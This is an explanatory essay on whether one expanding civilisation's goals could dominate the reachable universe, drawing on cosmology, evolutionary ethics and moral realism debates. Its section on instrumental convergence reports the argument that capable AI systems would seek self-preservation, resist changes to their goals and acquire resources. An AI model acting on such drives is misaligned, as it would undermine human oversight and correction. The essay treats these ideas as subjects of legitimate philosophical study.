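# Would one civilisation's goals come to govern the cosmos?

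## What it would mean for one civilisation to govern the cosmos

If several technological civilisations arise in the same universe, their goals may be the same, differ, or converge over time. They may also start at very different times, and the first may be able to decide the outcome for the others. Cosmologists and philosophers who have worked on parts of this problem use "civilisation" loosely, for any population or system of agents able to act on a technological scale, including machines that have replaced the species that built them.

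The physicist Olson (2017) imagines two civilisations in galaxies billions of light years apart in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*. One begins to spread from galaxy to galaxy long before the other is ready to, and each wants as much matter and energy as it can get. Suppose also that one wants to fill its galaxies with happy living beings, and the other wants to turn its galaxies into machinery for an endless calculation. Whose aims will have shaped the galaxies once both have stopped spreading?

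One civilisation "governing" the cosmos can mean that it holds the territory, that it can tell other civilisations what to do, or that they all come to live by the same rules. Olson addresses only territory. He assigns each place to whichever civilisation got there first, and works out who ends up with what from the starting times, the distance and the speed of travel.

### Command, ownership and norms

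The most literal meaning of "govern" is command. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme form of command a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

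The definition allows for many kinds of agency. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton need not control everything. It may contain an enormous number of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it.

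Bostrom also allows two forms of singleton that are agencies only in a very loose sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values and everyone who holds them as a singleton. He would also count a moral code that spreads on its own. Such a code might require its followers to favour one another, so that once enough agents obey it and can check on one another, the rest have a selfish reason to join. For Bostrom, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, for instance to stop an arms race or a wasteful race to colonise space.

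The broad definition makes sense for that purpose, but it is too broad for the question of who governs, because it applies one word to both a conquered galaxy and a galaxy where everybody happens to agree. It is clearer to keep "command" for cases where an identifiable body makes decisions and can make others comply, and to treat common values and common codes as norms.

Bostrom then proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. His main reason is that people have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, a trend that points to a single order at the end. Better surveillance, or a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, could help a singleton form and might then make it permanent, though he grants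 that cryptography could have the opposite effect. Permanence would have both benefits and drawbacks. Unlike a state today, a singleton that went wrong would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it an example.

The historical trend gives little support to claims on a cosmic scale, because it is one series of events on one planet, and a messenger could cross any of the states involved within a human lifetime. The hypothesis also concerns only a single civilisation, so it could be true without two civilisations from different galaxies coming under one agency. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government on Earth would not be a singleton while independent space colonies or aliens were within reach, and many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

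Ownership means control of most of the resources. In Olson's model, the first civilisation to reach a point in space owns everything there. Norms are rules that all parties follow, regardless of who owns the stars. When one civilisation, or one group of them, shapes the norms of all the others in a region, this is usually called hegemony.

Any of the three can hold without the others. A singleton that only keeps the peace is in command but may own very little. A civilisation that has sent settlers across billions of light years may own, through them, a huge number of galaxies that it can no longer command. A self-enforcing code could spread among civilisations even if none of them is in charge or holds more than a small share of the resources. In the case of the two distant civilisations, the older one might take most of the galaxies and still have no say in what the younger one does with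 the rest.

### What the civilisations want

The more the two civilisations want the same thing, the less it matters which of them governs. They may share goals from the start. Two species that evolved separately may both want food, safety and protection for their young, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks it would not be very surprising if a random intelligent alien had such motives, because evolved creatures typically have them. Their goals may instead differ permanently, for example if one civilisation wants as many happy beings as possible, the other wants as many digits of pi as possible, and neither would change its goal with any amount of time or learning. Or their goals may differ at first and later converge. For example, two civilisations may begin with opposite views on whether the suffering of animals matters and come to agree after long reflection or long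 contact.

Two species that each want safety for their own young have goals that can be described in the same words, but they could still fight to the death over a planet. Shared goals make it unimportant who governs only if both parties want the same state of the world.

It also matters which goals they share. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most people want to be free of pain. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to other goals. Bostrom gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to do it, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about.

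Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. He also argues for an instrumental convergence thesis, that a wide range of final goals gives agents reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their final goals from being altered. Olson draws on related work that includes acquiring resources among these intermediate goals. If all this is right, two very capable civilisations could both gather matter and energy as fast as they can but have incompatible plans for it, so their similar behaviour would be a sign of competition. The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, though. How often evolution or engineering would produce minds with strange or clashing goals is a separate and harder question.

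### How far influence can travel

No message or spacecraft can travel faster than light. The usual vehicle in this literature is the self-reproducing probe, or von Neumann probe, an automated craft that lands on a suitable world, builds an industrial base from local material and makes copies of itself. The copies leave for other worlds and do the same, so their number grows exponentially and the sender needs to make only the first launch. In *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay for general readers, Olson writes that very fast probes from Earth could bring intelligent life to every star visible at night within 1,000 years. They would take less than a million years to fill the Milky Way and 20 million to fill the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together.

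Nobody has built such a probe. It would have to survive for millions of years while crossing between groups of galaxies, then brake and set up an outpost. Olson concedes that major problems remain, but he points out that insects are already small flying machines that find resources and reproduce. He also notes that only a small fraction of the probes would have to arrive.

If the probes work, a civilisation's domain, the volume it has settled, grows roughly as a sphere at constant speed, because making copies takes far less time than coasting from one galaxy to the next. Olson checked this on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with no single jump longer than 60 million light years. On average, the routes were only about 1 per cent longer than a straight line from home.

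He also gives both civilisations the same top speed, which amounts to assuming technological maturity, at least in propulsion. Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows, so further research gives little advantage. Once both civilisations have reached it, the older one no longer has better ships, and the only advantage left from its head start is the territory it gained. No one knows how long a civilisation would take to reach technological maturity.

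Over billions of light years the expansion of space matters as much as the speed of the probes. The gaps between groups of galaxies are growing, so a distance measured at departure is out of date on arrival. Cosmologists get round this with co-moving distance, which is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. On a co-moving map the galaxies stay roughly where they are, and a traveller makes slower and slower progress across the map as space stretches. With speed v as a fraction of the speed of light, a traveller who leaves now and never stops covers a co-moving distance of

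r = ∫ v / a(t) dt, taken from now to the infinite future.

Because the expansion is accelerating, a(t) grows so quickly that this distance is finite. For light, Olson calculates that it is about 16.7 billion light years. This distance is the event horizon, and nothing that leaves now can ever reach a galaxy beyond it. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gets 16.5 billion using slightly different values for the universe's contents and expansion rate. He estimates that the horizon contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe, and that about three galaxies become unreachable every year.

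A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light can get only a tenth as far as light can, so it can reach a thousandth of the volume and matter. One that set out earlier could reach more. Light that set out 9.7 billion years ago, when the universe was 4.1 billion years old, could eventually cover about 31 billion light years, nearly twice as far as light setting out today.

A civilisation could govern a smaller region than it could settle, because governing requires finding out whether orders were obeyed. A message must go out and an answer must come back, which halves the maximum distance to about 8.2 billion light years by Ord's figures. Halving the radius leaves an eighth of the volume, which is why Olson says that, with fast probes, seven out of eight of the galaxies a civilisation eventually reaches could never send it a message. Even the remaining eighth is a generous estimate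 of what it could govern, because a first picture from the nearest large galaxy would take at least 5 million years to come back, and in the far future the groups of galaxies lose contact with each other altogether.

So no civilisation can govern the whole universe by command. Nor can it own it all, because Ord notes that settling even the observable part is physically impossible, and cosmologists generally believe that the galaxies continue in much the same way beyond it. The question is open only for a single galaxy, or at most for the region one civilisation's probes can reach. Norms are a partial exception, because regions that never exchange a signal could still end up alike if reflection led every civilisation to the same values. But then no civilisation would have governed another, and it would make no difference which came first.

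All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant or nearly so. The universe's future expansion depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is −1. For any value from −1 up to −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies is ever reachable. Above −1/3, that limit disappears. Below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so any plan would have to be completed before then. The measurements available to Ord in 2021 put w within about 10 per cent of −1. He doubts that a universe without the limit would belong to one civilisation, since anyone expanding through it for long enough would run into others with similar ambitions on all sides.

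### What the evidence consists of

Nobody has observed another civilisation, and astronomers have found no cluster of engineered galaxies, but expanding civilisations could exist without our having seen them. A civilisation that expands at close to the speed of light travels only a little way behind the light that would reveal it, so outsiders would have little time to see it coming. Olson concludes that if very fast expansion is easy, present surveys would probably find nothing even if advanced life had already engineered a substantial fraction of the universe. Ord describes a civilisation that deliberately hides by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until the light from that activity could no longer warn anyone outside the region it will finally settle.

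The arguments therefore have to rest on other grounds, which vary in strength. The limits on signals and travel are the firmest, as they follow from measured quantities and one assumption about dark energy. Olson's model is exact as geometry, but it assumes that both civilisations are set on expanding and that neither wishes to share resources or fight over them. He calls this a default and a starting point. He also argues that a highly driven superintelligence spreading through an even distribution of galaxies may be easier to predict than the migrations of early humans, because extreme agents push against physical limits, and those limits are known. That is plausible for an agent with one simple aim, but much less so for a civilisation with internal disagreements. Analogies from human history draw on a single species that has never had to communicate across delays of a million years. The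 claims about goals are philosophical arguments, and arguing that some mixture of intelligence and purpose is possible does not establish how many civilisations would have it.

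## Whether similar origins would give civilisations similar goals

Two civilisations that have never been in contact cannot have learned their goals from each other. If they have the same goals before they meet, and before either has spent a long time reconsidering its values, the similarity must come from similar causes in both places.

Natural selection is the most plausible common cause of similar goals among civilisations. In *Xenophilosophy and the Knowledge of Ourselves*, a survey of thought experiments about aliens, Asla (2017) finds that the experiments usually rely on some or all of the same disputed assumptions: that the universe is the same for every intelligence, that life evolves in a roughly Darwinian way, and that intelligence requires some power of abstraction. If life does evolve that way, every biological civilisation descends from creatures that left more offspring than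 their rivals. A species whose members did not care about food, injury or reproduction would die out long before it could develop a civilisation.

### What natural selection and technology require

Selection can favour helping others as well as looking after oneself. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it. Biologists write the condition as rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is what the relative gains, and c is what the helper loses. For human full siblings r is 1/2, so a gene for helping a brother can spread if he gains more than twice what the helper loses.

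Helping can also spread among unrelated creatures if they meet often enough to return favours. In the simplest models, reciprocity survives when w > c/b, where w is the probability that the same two creatures will meet again. Neither inequality depends on DNA, hands or anything specific to the Earth, so both should apply to any creatures that inherit traits, reproduce and deal with one another.

Building a spacecraft takes knowledge that builds up over generations, specialists who depend on one another, and large projects that free riders could benefit from without contributing. Ants cooperate in huge numbers but don't design technology, and octopuses solve problems but live mostly alone. A species that reaches space would need both intelligence and cooperation among strangers, so it would probably have ways to reward contributors, punish cheats and keep track of who is reliable. Its members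 might well feel these rules as duties, as people do.

Some authors expect the similarities to go further. Asla's list of proposed common traits includes sociability, altruism, empathy and artistic ability. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), Barkow suggests that aliens whose intelligence evolved partly through competition for mates might make art to impress, and would probably at least recognise human art as art.

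Barkow's discussion of predation is less reassuring. Rabbits that freeze and hide badly get eaten, owls with poor eyesight starve, and ancestral humans probably killed members of rival kin groups. A species with that kind of past could be loyal to its own group but murderous towards outsiders. The two inequalities don't protect outsiders either, because a visitor from another planet has an r of zero and, if the meeting will never be repeated, a w of zero too.

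Asla retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Joel Kupperman that shows how much two civilisations' goals could differ. The Throgs, who are no cleverer than humans but have better technology, take over the Earth and live there peacefully until they discover that they enjoy watching a randomly chosen human being skinned alive. A group of eminent philosophers cannot talk them out of it. The Throgs recognise moral duties, but only those that rest on an agreement between equals or on the general conditions of Throg life, and neither kind covers humans. They could meet every requirement for building a technological society and still treat other species terribly.

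### What Ruse thought aliens would share

The philosopher Ruse (1985) discussed alien morality in an essay called *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* His general view is that morality is a product of evolution. In the same year, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson called ethics "an illusion put in place by natural selection to make us good cooperators". In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, they also objected to treating ethical premises like mathematical propositions, as eternal truths independent of human evolution.

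Ruse rejects social Darwinism, the doctrine that the strong should be left to win. He follows Hume in holding that we cannot derive obligations directly from facts about evolution, so those facts do not by themselves show that people or aliens ought to imitate natural selection.

According to Asla, Ruse named causality as an idea that intelligent aliens would share with humans, and the greatest happiness principle, which tells people to promote as much happiness as possible, as a moral rule they might share. He doubted, however, that the prohibition of rape would hold on every planet. People hold few moral rules with more conviction, but he thought this one might depend on humans having sexes, so a species without them might not have the rule.

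Different civilisations are plausibly more likely to share a general moral principle than a particular rule. Some concern for the welfare of others is useful in any cooperative species, while particular prohibitions depend on what its members' bodies are like and how they can hurt one another. But the greatest happiness principle doesn't specify whose happiness counts, so the Throgs could adopt it, count only their own happiness, and act as before.

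In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, Ruse says that Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality", and in *An Interview with Michael Ruse* he told Sommers that morality is an invention of the genes. On this view, two species would agree only as far as selection had pushed them the same way, so Ruse would not have taken their agreement on the principle as evidence that both had discovered a moral truth.

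In *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, the philosopher Richards (2019) agrees with Ruse and Wilson that the human moral system comes from an evolved moral capacity, much as Darwin proposed. But unlike them, he thinks it impossible that aliens could have a radically different system, or that a few changes in the human past could have produced one. They disagree about how much natural selection allows moral systems to vary. Richards would be right only if every technological species needed cooperation and only one kind of morality could sustain it. The variety of possible bodies and ways of life makes the second condition hard to believe.

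### How far bodies and histories could pull goals apart

The values of the terms in the two inequalities vary between species. In a species of clones, r is 1, so a gene for self-sacrifice can spread whenever the other clone gains more than the helper loses. Such creatures might care little about individual survival and see no point in individual rights. In a species whose members seldom meet the same individual twice, w is low, so reciprocity is less likely to evolve.

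*Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, offers more extreme cases. Intelligent but very solitary creatures, something like octopuses, might have no notion of truthfulness or of returning a favour. A society with too many female births might permit killing infants or wives. A species that could not survive without cannibalism might consider murder or suicide deeply moral.

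Aliens like these are easy to invent, but imagination is a poor guide to what exists. Asla recounts that Kant supposed in 1755 that the inhabitants of planets further from the Sun would be made of finer matter and so feel less pull from their passions. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, observes that imaginary aliens tend to act out their inventor's philosophy. He illustrates this with a parable by the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor shows a saddler an imaginative new design. The saddler replies that he would be just as imaginative if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather as the professor did. Kracher thinks imaginary aliens can inform moral arguments only if they could exist, or very nearly exist, in our universe. In his view, the sinless aliens in C. S. Lewis's novels fail this test because evolution, as scientists understand it, could not have produced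 them.

The solitary octopuses could perhaps evolve, but it is hard to see how they would work together to build spacecraft. The cannibals are more of a problem. Many fish lay thousands of eggs, few of which can survive, and a social species could in principle reproduce this way. Its adults might trade, keep promises and build spacecraft together while eating most of their young. Such a species would meet every condition for technology, but humans would still find its plans for a new planet appalling.

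Accidents of history matter as well as biology. In *Cosmocultural Evolution*, Lupisella reports the view that complex life, intelligence and culture depend so heavily on historical accident that they may be exceedingly rare. Rarity does not imply variety, since they could still turn out much the same each time they arose. But people with nearly the same genes have formed very different cultures. They have built slave empires and abolished slavery, and have devoted their lives to prayer, conquest or science. It would be surprising if separate species on separate planets varied less.

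### The same means for different ends

Agents with very different final goals may still behave similarly, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any capable goal-seeking machine would try to protect itself, keep its goals from being altered and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom adds better reasoning and technology to this list of aims.

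The reasoning does not depend on what the agent wants. An agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal, and one whose goal has changed will stop pursuing the old one. Better reasoning and better technology help with almost any project, and every physical project needs matter and energy.

The civilisation that wants happy beings and the one that wants digits of pi would both launch probes, mine asteroids, build power stations around stars and guard what they had built. A distant astronomer might be unable to tell them apart. If both reached the same unclaimed galaxy and the first took a fraction x of its stars, the second would get 1 − x. A star used to support happy beings could not be used to calculate pi, so every gain for one side would be an equal loss for the other.

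Two civilisations would get on better if their means were less alike. If one could use only gas giants and the other only rocky planets, they could share the galaxy without any agreement. A common final goal would also make x unimportant, provided neither side minded who achieved it. Similar means with different ends are the worst combination, although competition for resources need not lead to war, since fighting would destroy some of what both sides want.

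The thesis describes what an agent has reason to do, but a civilisation may not behave like a single agent, because its factions may disagree. Its goals may also need only a modest amount of material. People sometimes leave resources they could take. The states that govern Antarctica by treaty have banned mining there, though several of them claim parts of the continent. A civilisation with a limited goal would still have some reason to gather a reserve against accidents and rivals, but it would have less reason to keep gathering material than one that can always use another star.

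### Counting civilisations by what they will own

Another argument for similarity is based on the idea that most civilisations may make very little difference to the cosmos. Suppose that 100 civilisations arise, that 90 never leave their home galaxies, and that the other ten settle a million galaxies each. Even if each of the 90 owned its whole galaxy, together they would hold less than a thousandth of one per cent of the occupied galaxies. Predicting which goals will shape most of the galaxies therefore requires weighting civilisations by the resources they will take, rather than counting them equally.

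Most individuals within an expanding civilisation may have little influence too. Those who do are its "shapers", defined as the smallest group whose characteristics would let an observer predict the civilisation's eventual impact 80 per cent as well as the characteristics of the whole civilisation would. Earth might have ten shapers if a few people controlled the decisive technology, or ten thousand if control were more widely spread.

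On this argument, shapers are the winners of a long series of races in which the leader gains most of the benefit. The first race is between kinds of chemistry. Life based on carbon and water has an advantage because its ingredients are common, carbon forms bonds that are stable but not too stable, and water is a good solvent. The next is between planets, and those that stay habitable for billions of years while remaining geologically active are likely to do best. Among species, the probable winners live on land, can handle objects, have large brains and learn well from one another. The later winners are regions with plenty of people and energy, then states that reward science and trade, then the organisations that first build the machines needed for expansion, and finally the individuals who direct them.

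Each race eliminates some kinds of mind, and disasters eliminate more, because civilisations that cannot cooperate are more likely to destroy themselves in a nuclear or biological war before they can spread. Economic life may also push the survivors towards cooperation. Any large society has to pay for projects that benefit everyone and stop people who act on behalf of others from cheating them, so it benefits from accountability and honesty.

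These filters narrow the range of likely values, but the starting range is so enormous that a much narrower one can still be wide. Let p_i be the probability, weighted by resources, that an expanding civilisation has final goal i. If two civilisations get their goals independently, the probability that they have the same one is Σ p_i². With 1,000 equally likely goals, this is 0.1 per cent. If the races and disasters eliminated 990 of the goals and left the rest equally likely, it would rise to 10 per cent, so the two civilisations would still differ nine times out of ten. These numbers are invented, and real goals can partly overlap.

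Winning the races also depends more on ability than on goals. An unusually quick, well-organised and ambitious civilisation could want to create happy beings or to calculate digits of pi. If civilisations shared this ambition, they would only compete harder. The later races closely resemble Earth's recent history, and other species might develop differently. A species that lived in hives might reach space without rival states or private companies, and those who shaped it might have little in common with powerful humans.

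A more cautious version of the argument is easier to defend. Without evidence that humanity is unusual among expanding civilisations, nobody has strong grounds to predict that its descendants will use their resources better or worse than the others, from an impartial point of view. But the outcomes could still differ. Two sealed envelopes, each with an even chance of holding nothing or £100, have the same expected value, yet their contents will differ half the time.

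### Machine successors

All the arguments from evolution weaken if machines replace the species that built them. Natural selection favours traits that help leave descendants, but engineers keep whatever performs well on the tasks they set, so a machine could have little of the kin care and reciprocity that its makers needed. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, being intelligent would not give it those traits. Two very similar species could then leave behind machines with quite different goals, because one kept control of what it built and the other made a mistake.

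The futurist Smart, in an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, expects the reverse. He thinks life on Earth-like planets everywhere will become post-biological, and will then be more ethical, empathic and self-restrained than biological life could be. He argues that in evolution the network of connected organisms outlasts any individual or group, and that leading networks develop stronger ethics as they become more complex. As evidence, he cites histories of declining violence such as Steven Pinker's.

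Smart admits that there is little science today to prove or disprove these beliefs. A reader of the essay objected that culture, rather than any built-in course of development, determines people's beliefs and behaviour, and that a collapse of civilisation could undo the progress. The human record is also a weak basis for predictions about machines. If people have become gentler, they did so as creatures with evolved emotions who needed one another, and a machine may have neither those emotions nor that need.

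Smart also suspects that advanced intelligence turns inward, towards ever smaller and denser forms, instead of spreading to the stars. If that happened everywhere, civilisations would never compete for galaxies. But the prediction would fail if even one civilisation expanded, because it could take what all the others had left alone.

### How good an alien-run future would be by human standards

Suppose that one expanding civilisation, not descended from humanity, came to control most of the reachable galaxies. No one has the data to calculate how good that would be, because humanity, which is doing the judging, is the only known technological species. Any probability given for a good or bad outcome is only a personal guess, but we can identify what that guess should take into account.

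Much of the value of an alien civilisation depends on whether its members are conscious. Intelligence and conscious experience go together in people, but nobody knows whether they must. If intelligence can exist without consciousness, a civilisation might fill its galaxies with intricate machinery and have no one there to enjoy it. Many people would call that a waste, but others might find some value in a strange and complex culture even if none of its members felt anything.

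Partial similarity to humans would not always make the outcome better. A civilisation that cares only about digits of pi would probably create little happiness or suffering. One with more human-like minds would be more likely to care about pleasure and pain, and so to produce a great deal of either. It might build worlds that people would love to live in, but it might also enjoy cruelty, as some humans have.

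How far the aliens' concern extends would also matter. People often care about strangers who can do nothing for them, perhaps because human ancestors lived in groups where habitual generosity was useful and the benefit of each favour was too hard to calculate. If another species' ancestors could tell exactly when kindness would benefit them, that species might not have evolved this habit. It could treat its own members fairly and still give no thought to the younger species in its path.

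## Whether reflection would bring different goals together

Two civilisations with different final goals might come to share the same ones if both learned enough and thought for long enough. Learning facts can change people's instrumental goals. Someone who supports the death penalty because they think it deters murder may stop supporting it if they become convinced that it doesn't, but their final goal, fewer murders, stays the same. It is harder to say whether knowledge and thought could change what a civilisation wants for its own sake, and whether they would push every civilisation in the same direction.

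### The argument from moral truth

The main reason to expect agreement is moral realism. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, defines realism about value as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and considered judgements. If the wrongness of cruelty is one of these truths, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, however long they had thought about it.

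Antirealists deny that there are such truths. Many still think people can be mistaken about values, for example by holding a judgement they would give up if they reached what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where all their judgements fit together. Others go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, A. J. Ayer thought that calling theft wrong only expresses disapproval, so the statement cannot be true or false. Error theorists think moral judgements are attempts to state truths, but that they systematically fail.

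Realism suggests the following argument for convergence:

1. Some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any civilisation with enough knowledge and thought would find these truths.
3. Any civilisation that found them would be moved to adopt them as its final goals.
4. So all civilisations with enough knowledge and thought would have the same final goals.

Moral realism alone doesn't show that different civilisations' goals would converge. The civilisations would also have to discover the moral truths and be motivated by them. Some truths can't be discovered, such as how many dinosaurs were alive on a particular day. Others are easy to discover but don't motivate anyone. Two distant civilisations would probably both prove that there is no largest prime number, but the proof wouldn't change what either of them wanted.

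Even if all three premises are true, the civilisations might not agree on everything. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realists need only claim that some moral truths are objective, not that all of them are. The objective truths might also set civilisations against each other, for example if one of them were that each civilisation should put its own members first.

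### Being moved by the truth

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. Internalists think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must feel some reluctance to do it, so a person who feels no reluctance at all to steal does not really believe that stealing is wrong. Externalists think someone could sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and feel no reluctance to steal.

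If internalism is true, every civilisation that found the moral truth would have some motive to follow it, although other motives could be stronger. If externalism is true, a civilisation would also need a desire to do what is right in order to be motivated, and evolution may have given that desire to some species and not to others. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that even if we know many mind-independent moral truths, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, a civilisation could know every moral fact and still have to decide whether to act on any of them.

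The orthogonality thesis is also relevant here. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A mind could be extremely good at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

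Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent mind would not necessarily come to believe the moral truth and change its goals to match. If David Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, moral beliefs alone would not change what the mind wanted. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume. The mind might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might never form those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

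He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. In the same way, a mind could lack whatever ability it takes to appreciate moral facts without being any worse at getting what it wants.

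So the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence, in this narrow sense, does not guarantee any particular goal. It is compatible with there being moral truths, and even with those truths moving everyone who fully understood them. Bostrom adds that a mind with an arbitrary goal might be hard to build in practice. Minds like the sand-counter could also be rare among civilisations, because the skills a species needs to build spacecraft together may come with the ability to appreciate moral facts.

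Some civilisations might also refuse to reflect, because almost any agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate, or one that changes its goals so that others can trust it. He suggests humans often let their values change because they do not know exactly what those values are. A civilisation unsure of its goals would have more reason to examine them than one that could state them exactly.

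### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street challenges the other step, that reasoners would find the moral truth. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Selection worked on basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a favour calls for one in return, and these tendencies later shaped the judgements people put into words.

Different tendencies would have led to different judgements. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon accept the killers as mates. If humans had evolved more like lions, they might see nothing wrong with this. If they had evolved more like social insects, they might think their own survival good only when it helped the community. Street is imagining alternative humans, but aliens could have evolved in similar ways.

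A realist has to explain how this evolutionary influence relates to moral truth. Suppose first that there is no relation. Street argues that our values could then match the moral truth only by luck, just as a boat left to the wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. A realist might answer that we can correct our values through reflection. Street replies that we can test a value judgement only against our other value judgements, together with ordinary facts. If evolution shaped all our value judgements without regard to moral truth, the ones we test with are as suspect as the ones we are testing.

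If there is instead a relation, the realist can say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths, just as cheetahs survived because they were fast. Street calls this the tracking account and judges it as a scientific hypothesis. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they ought to feed their children fed them, so more of the children survived, whether or not the thought was true.

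Her explanation needs no independent moral facts. It also makes the advantage easy to understand, whereas it is unclear how failing to notice a moral truth would kill anyone, since moral truths cannot physically harm people. And it covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who also rejects this tendency cannot explain it as the recognition of a truth.

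Street concedes that her argument depends on evolutionary speculation but thinks the outlines are secure enough. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail, so realists can still use it.

If Street is right, two alien civilisations could each work their inherited values into a coherent whole, and neither would have any reason to think it had come closer to a truth independent of both. On some theories they would not be disagreeing about what is good, though they would still want different things done with the galaxy. Street describes two communities whose attitudes attach the word "good" to different things. When one says that the good is N and the other says that it is M, each is right in its own sense of the word.

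In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune defends realism by considering two possibilities. The first is that pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, and pain usually bad. Evolution made our ancestors seek food, sex, status and their children's welfare by making these things pleasant. If pleasure is usually good, the things they came to value were usually good too, because they were pleasant. Selection could therefore push beliefs towards the truth without anyone having to detect it. The second possibility is that pleasure is not usually good, or pain is not usually bad. Most of our value judgements would then probably be false, but Skarsaune thinks that would be the correct conclusion and no special problem for realists.

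Evolution also gave people tendencies that have less to do with pleasure and pain, and Skarsaune thinks these have a weaker hold on our beliefs. For instance, Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism. *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch, 2010) offers a similar explanation that starts from the value of survival.

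This may be enough to defend moral knowledge, but it gives little support to convergence. Skarsaune assumes only that a creature's pleasure is good for that creature. The Throgs, the imaginary aliens who enjoy watching a human being skinned alive, could accept this and keep watching. Every species could be right about what was good for itself and still want the others' planets. To agree on what to do with the planets, they would need to believe that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Skarsaune treats that as a separate claim, and it is hard to see why natural selection would lead a species to believe it about aliens.

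### The case against convergence

The most detailed argument against convergence is in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. It is mainly about humanity's descendants, but much of it applies to any two groups with different starting points. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to act on it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence.

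The motive has to be a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else mattered more does not have this motive. The accuracy also has to be high, because the essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two groups that agreed about nearly everything could still each think the other's ideal future had lost most of what mattered.

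People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought thinks this is weak evidence that they would agree in the future, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only the satisfaction of desires matters would both want to cure malaria. If they could redesign life completely, the first might create uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might think almost worthless.

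Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Civilisations that had never met would not put such pressure on each other.

The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. If two people start at the same spot and each walks ten metres in any direction, they will still be close together. If they each walk 100 miles, they could end up very far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason they agree.

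The simplest mathematical version is a random walk. Suppose two walkers start a distance D apart, and each takes n independent steps of typical length s, with no preferred direction. The average of the squared distance between them is then

D² + 2ns².

D may be small for two humans, but it could be enormous from the start for two civilisations, and each step of this kind of reflection would on average add to it.

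The result changes if something pulls both walkers towards the same place. Suppose that each step also closes 1 per cent of the remaining distance to a fixed point. After 1,000 steps, less than a ten-thousandth of their original separation would be left, and only the random part of their recent steps would keep them apart. Forethought describes reflection as at least partially random, which allows for some pull. It then considers whether realism or antirealism would provide a strong enough pull, and concludes that neither can be relied on to do so.

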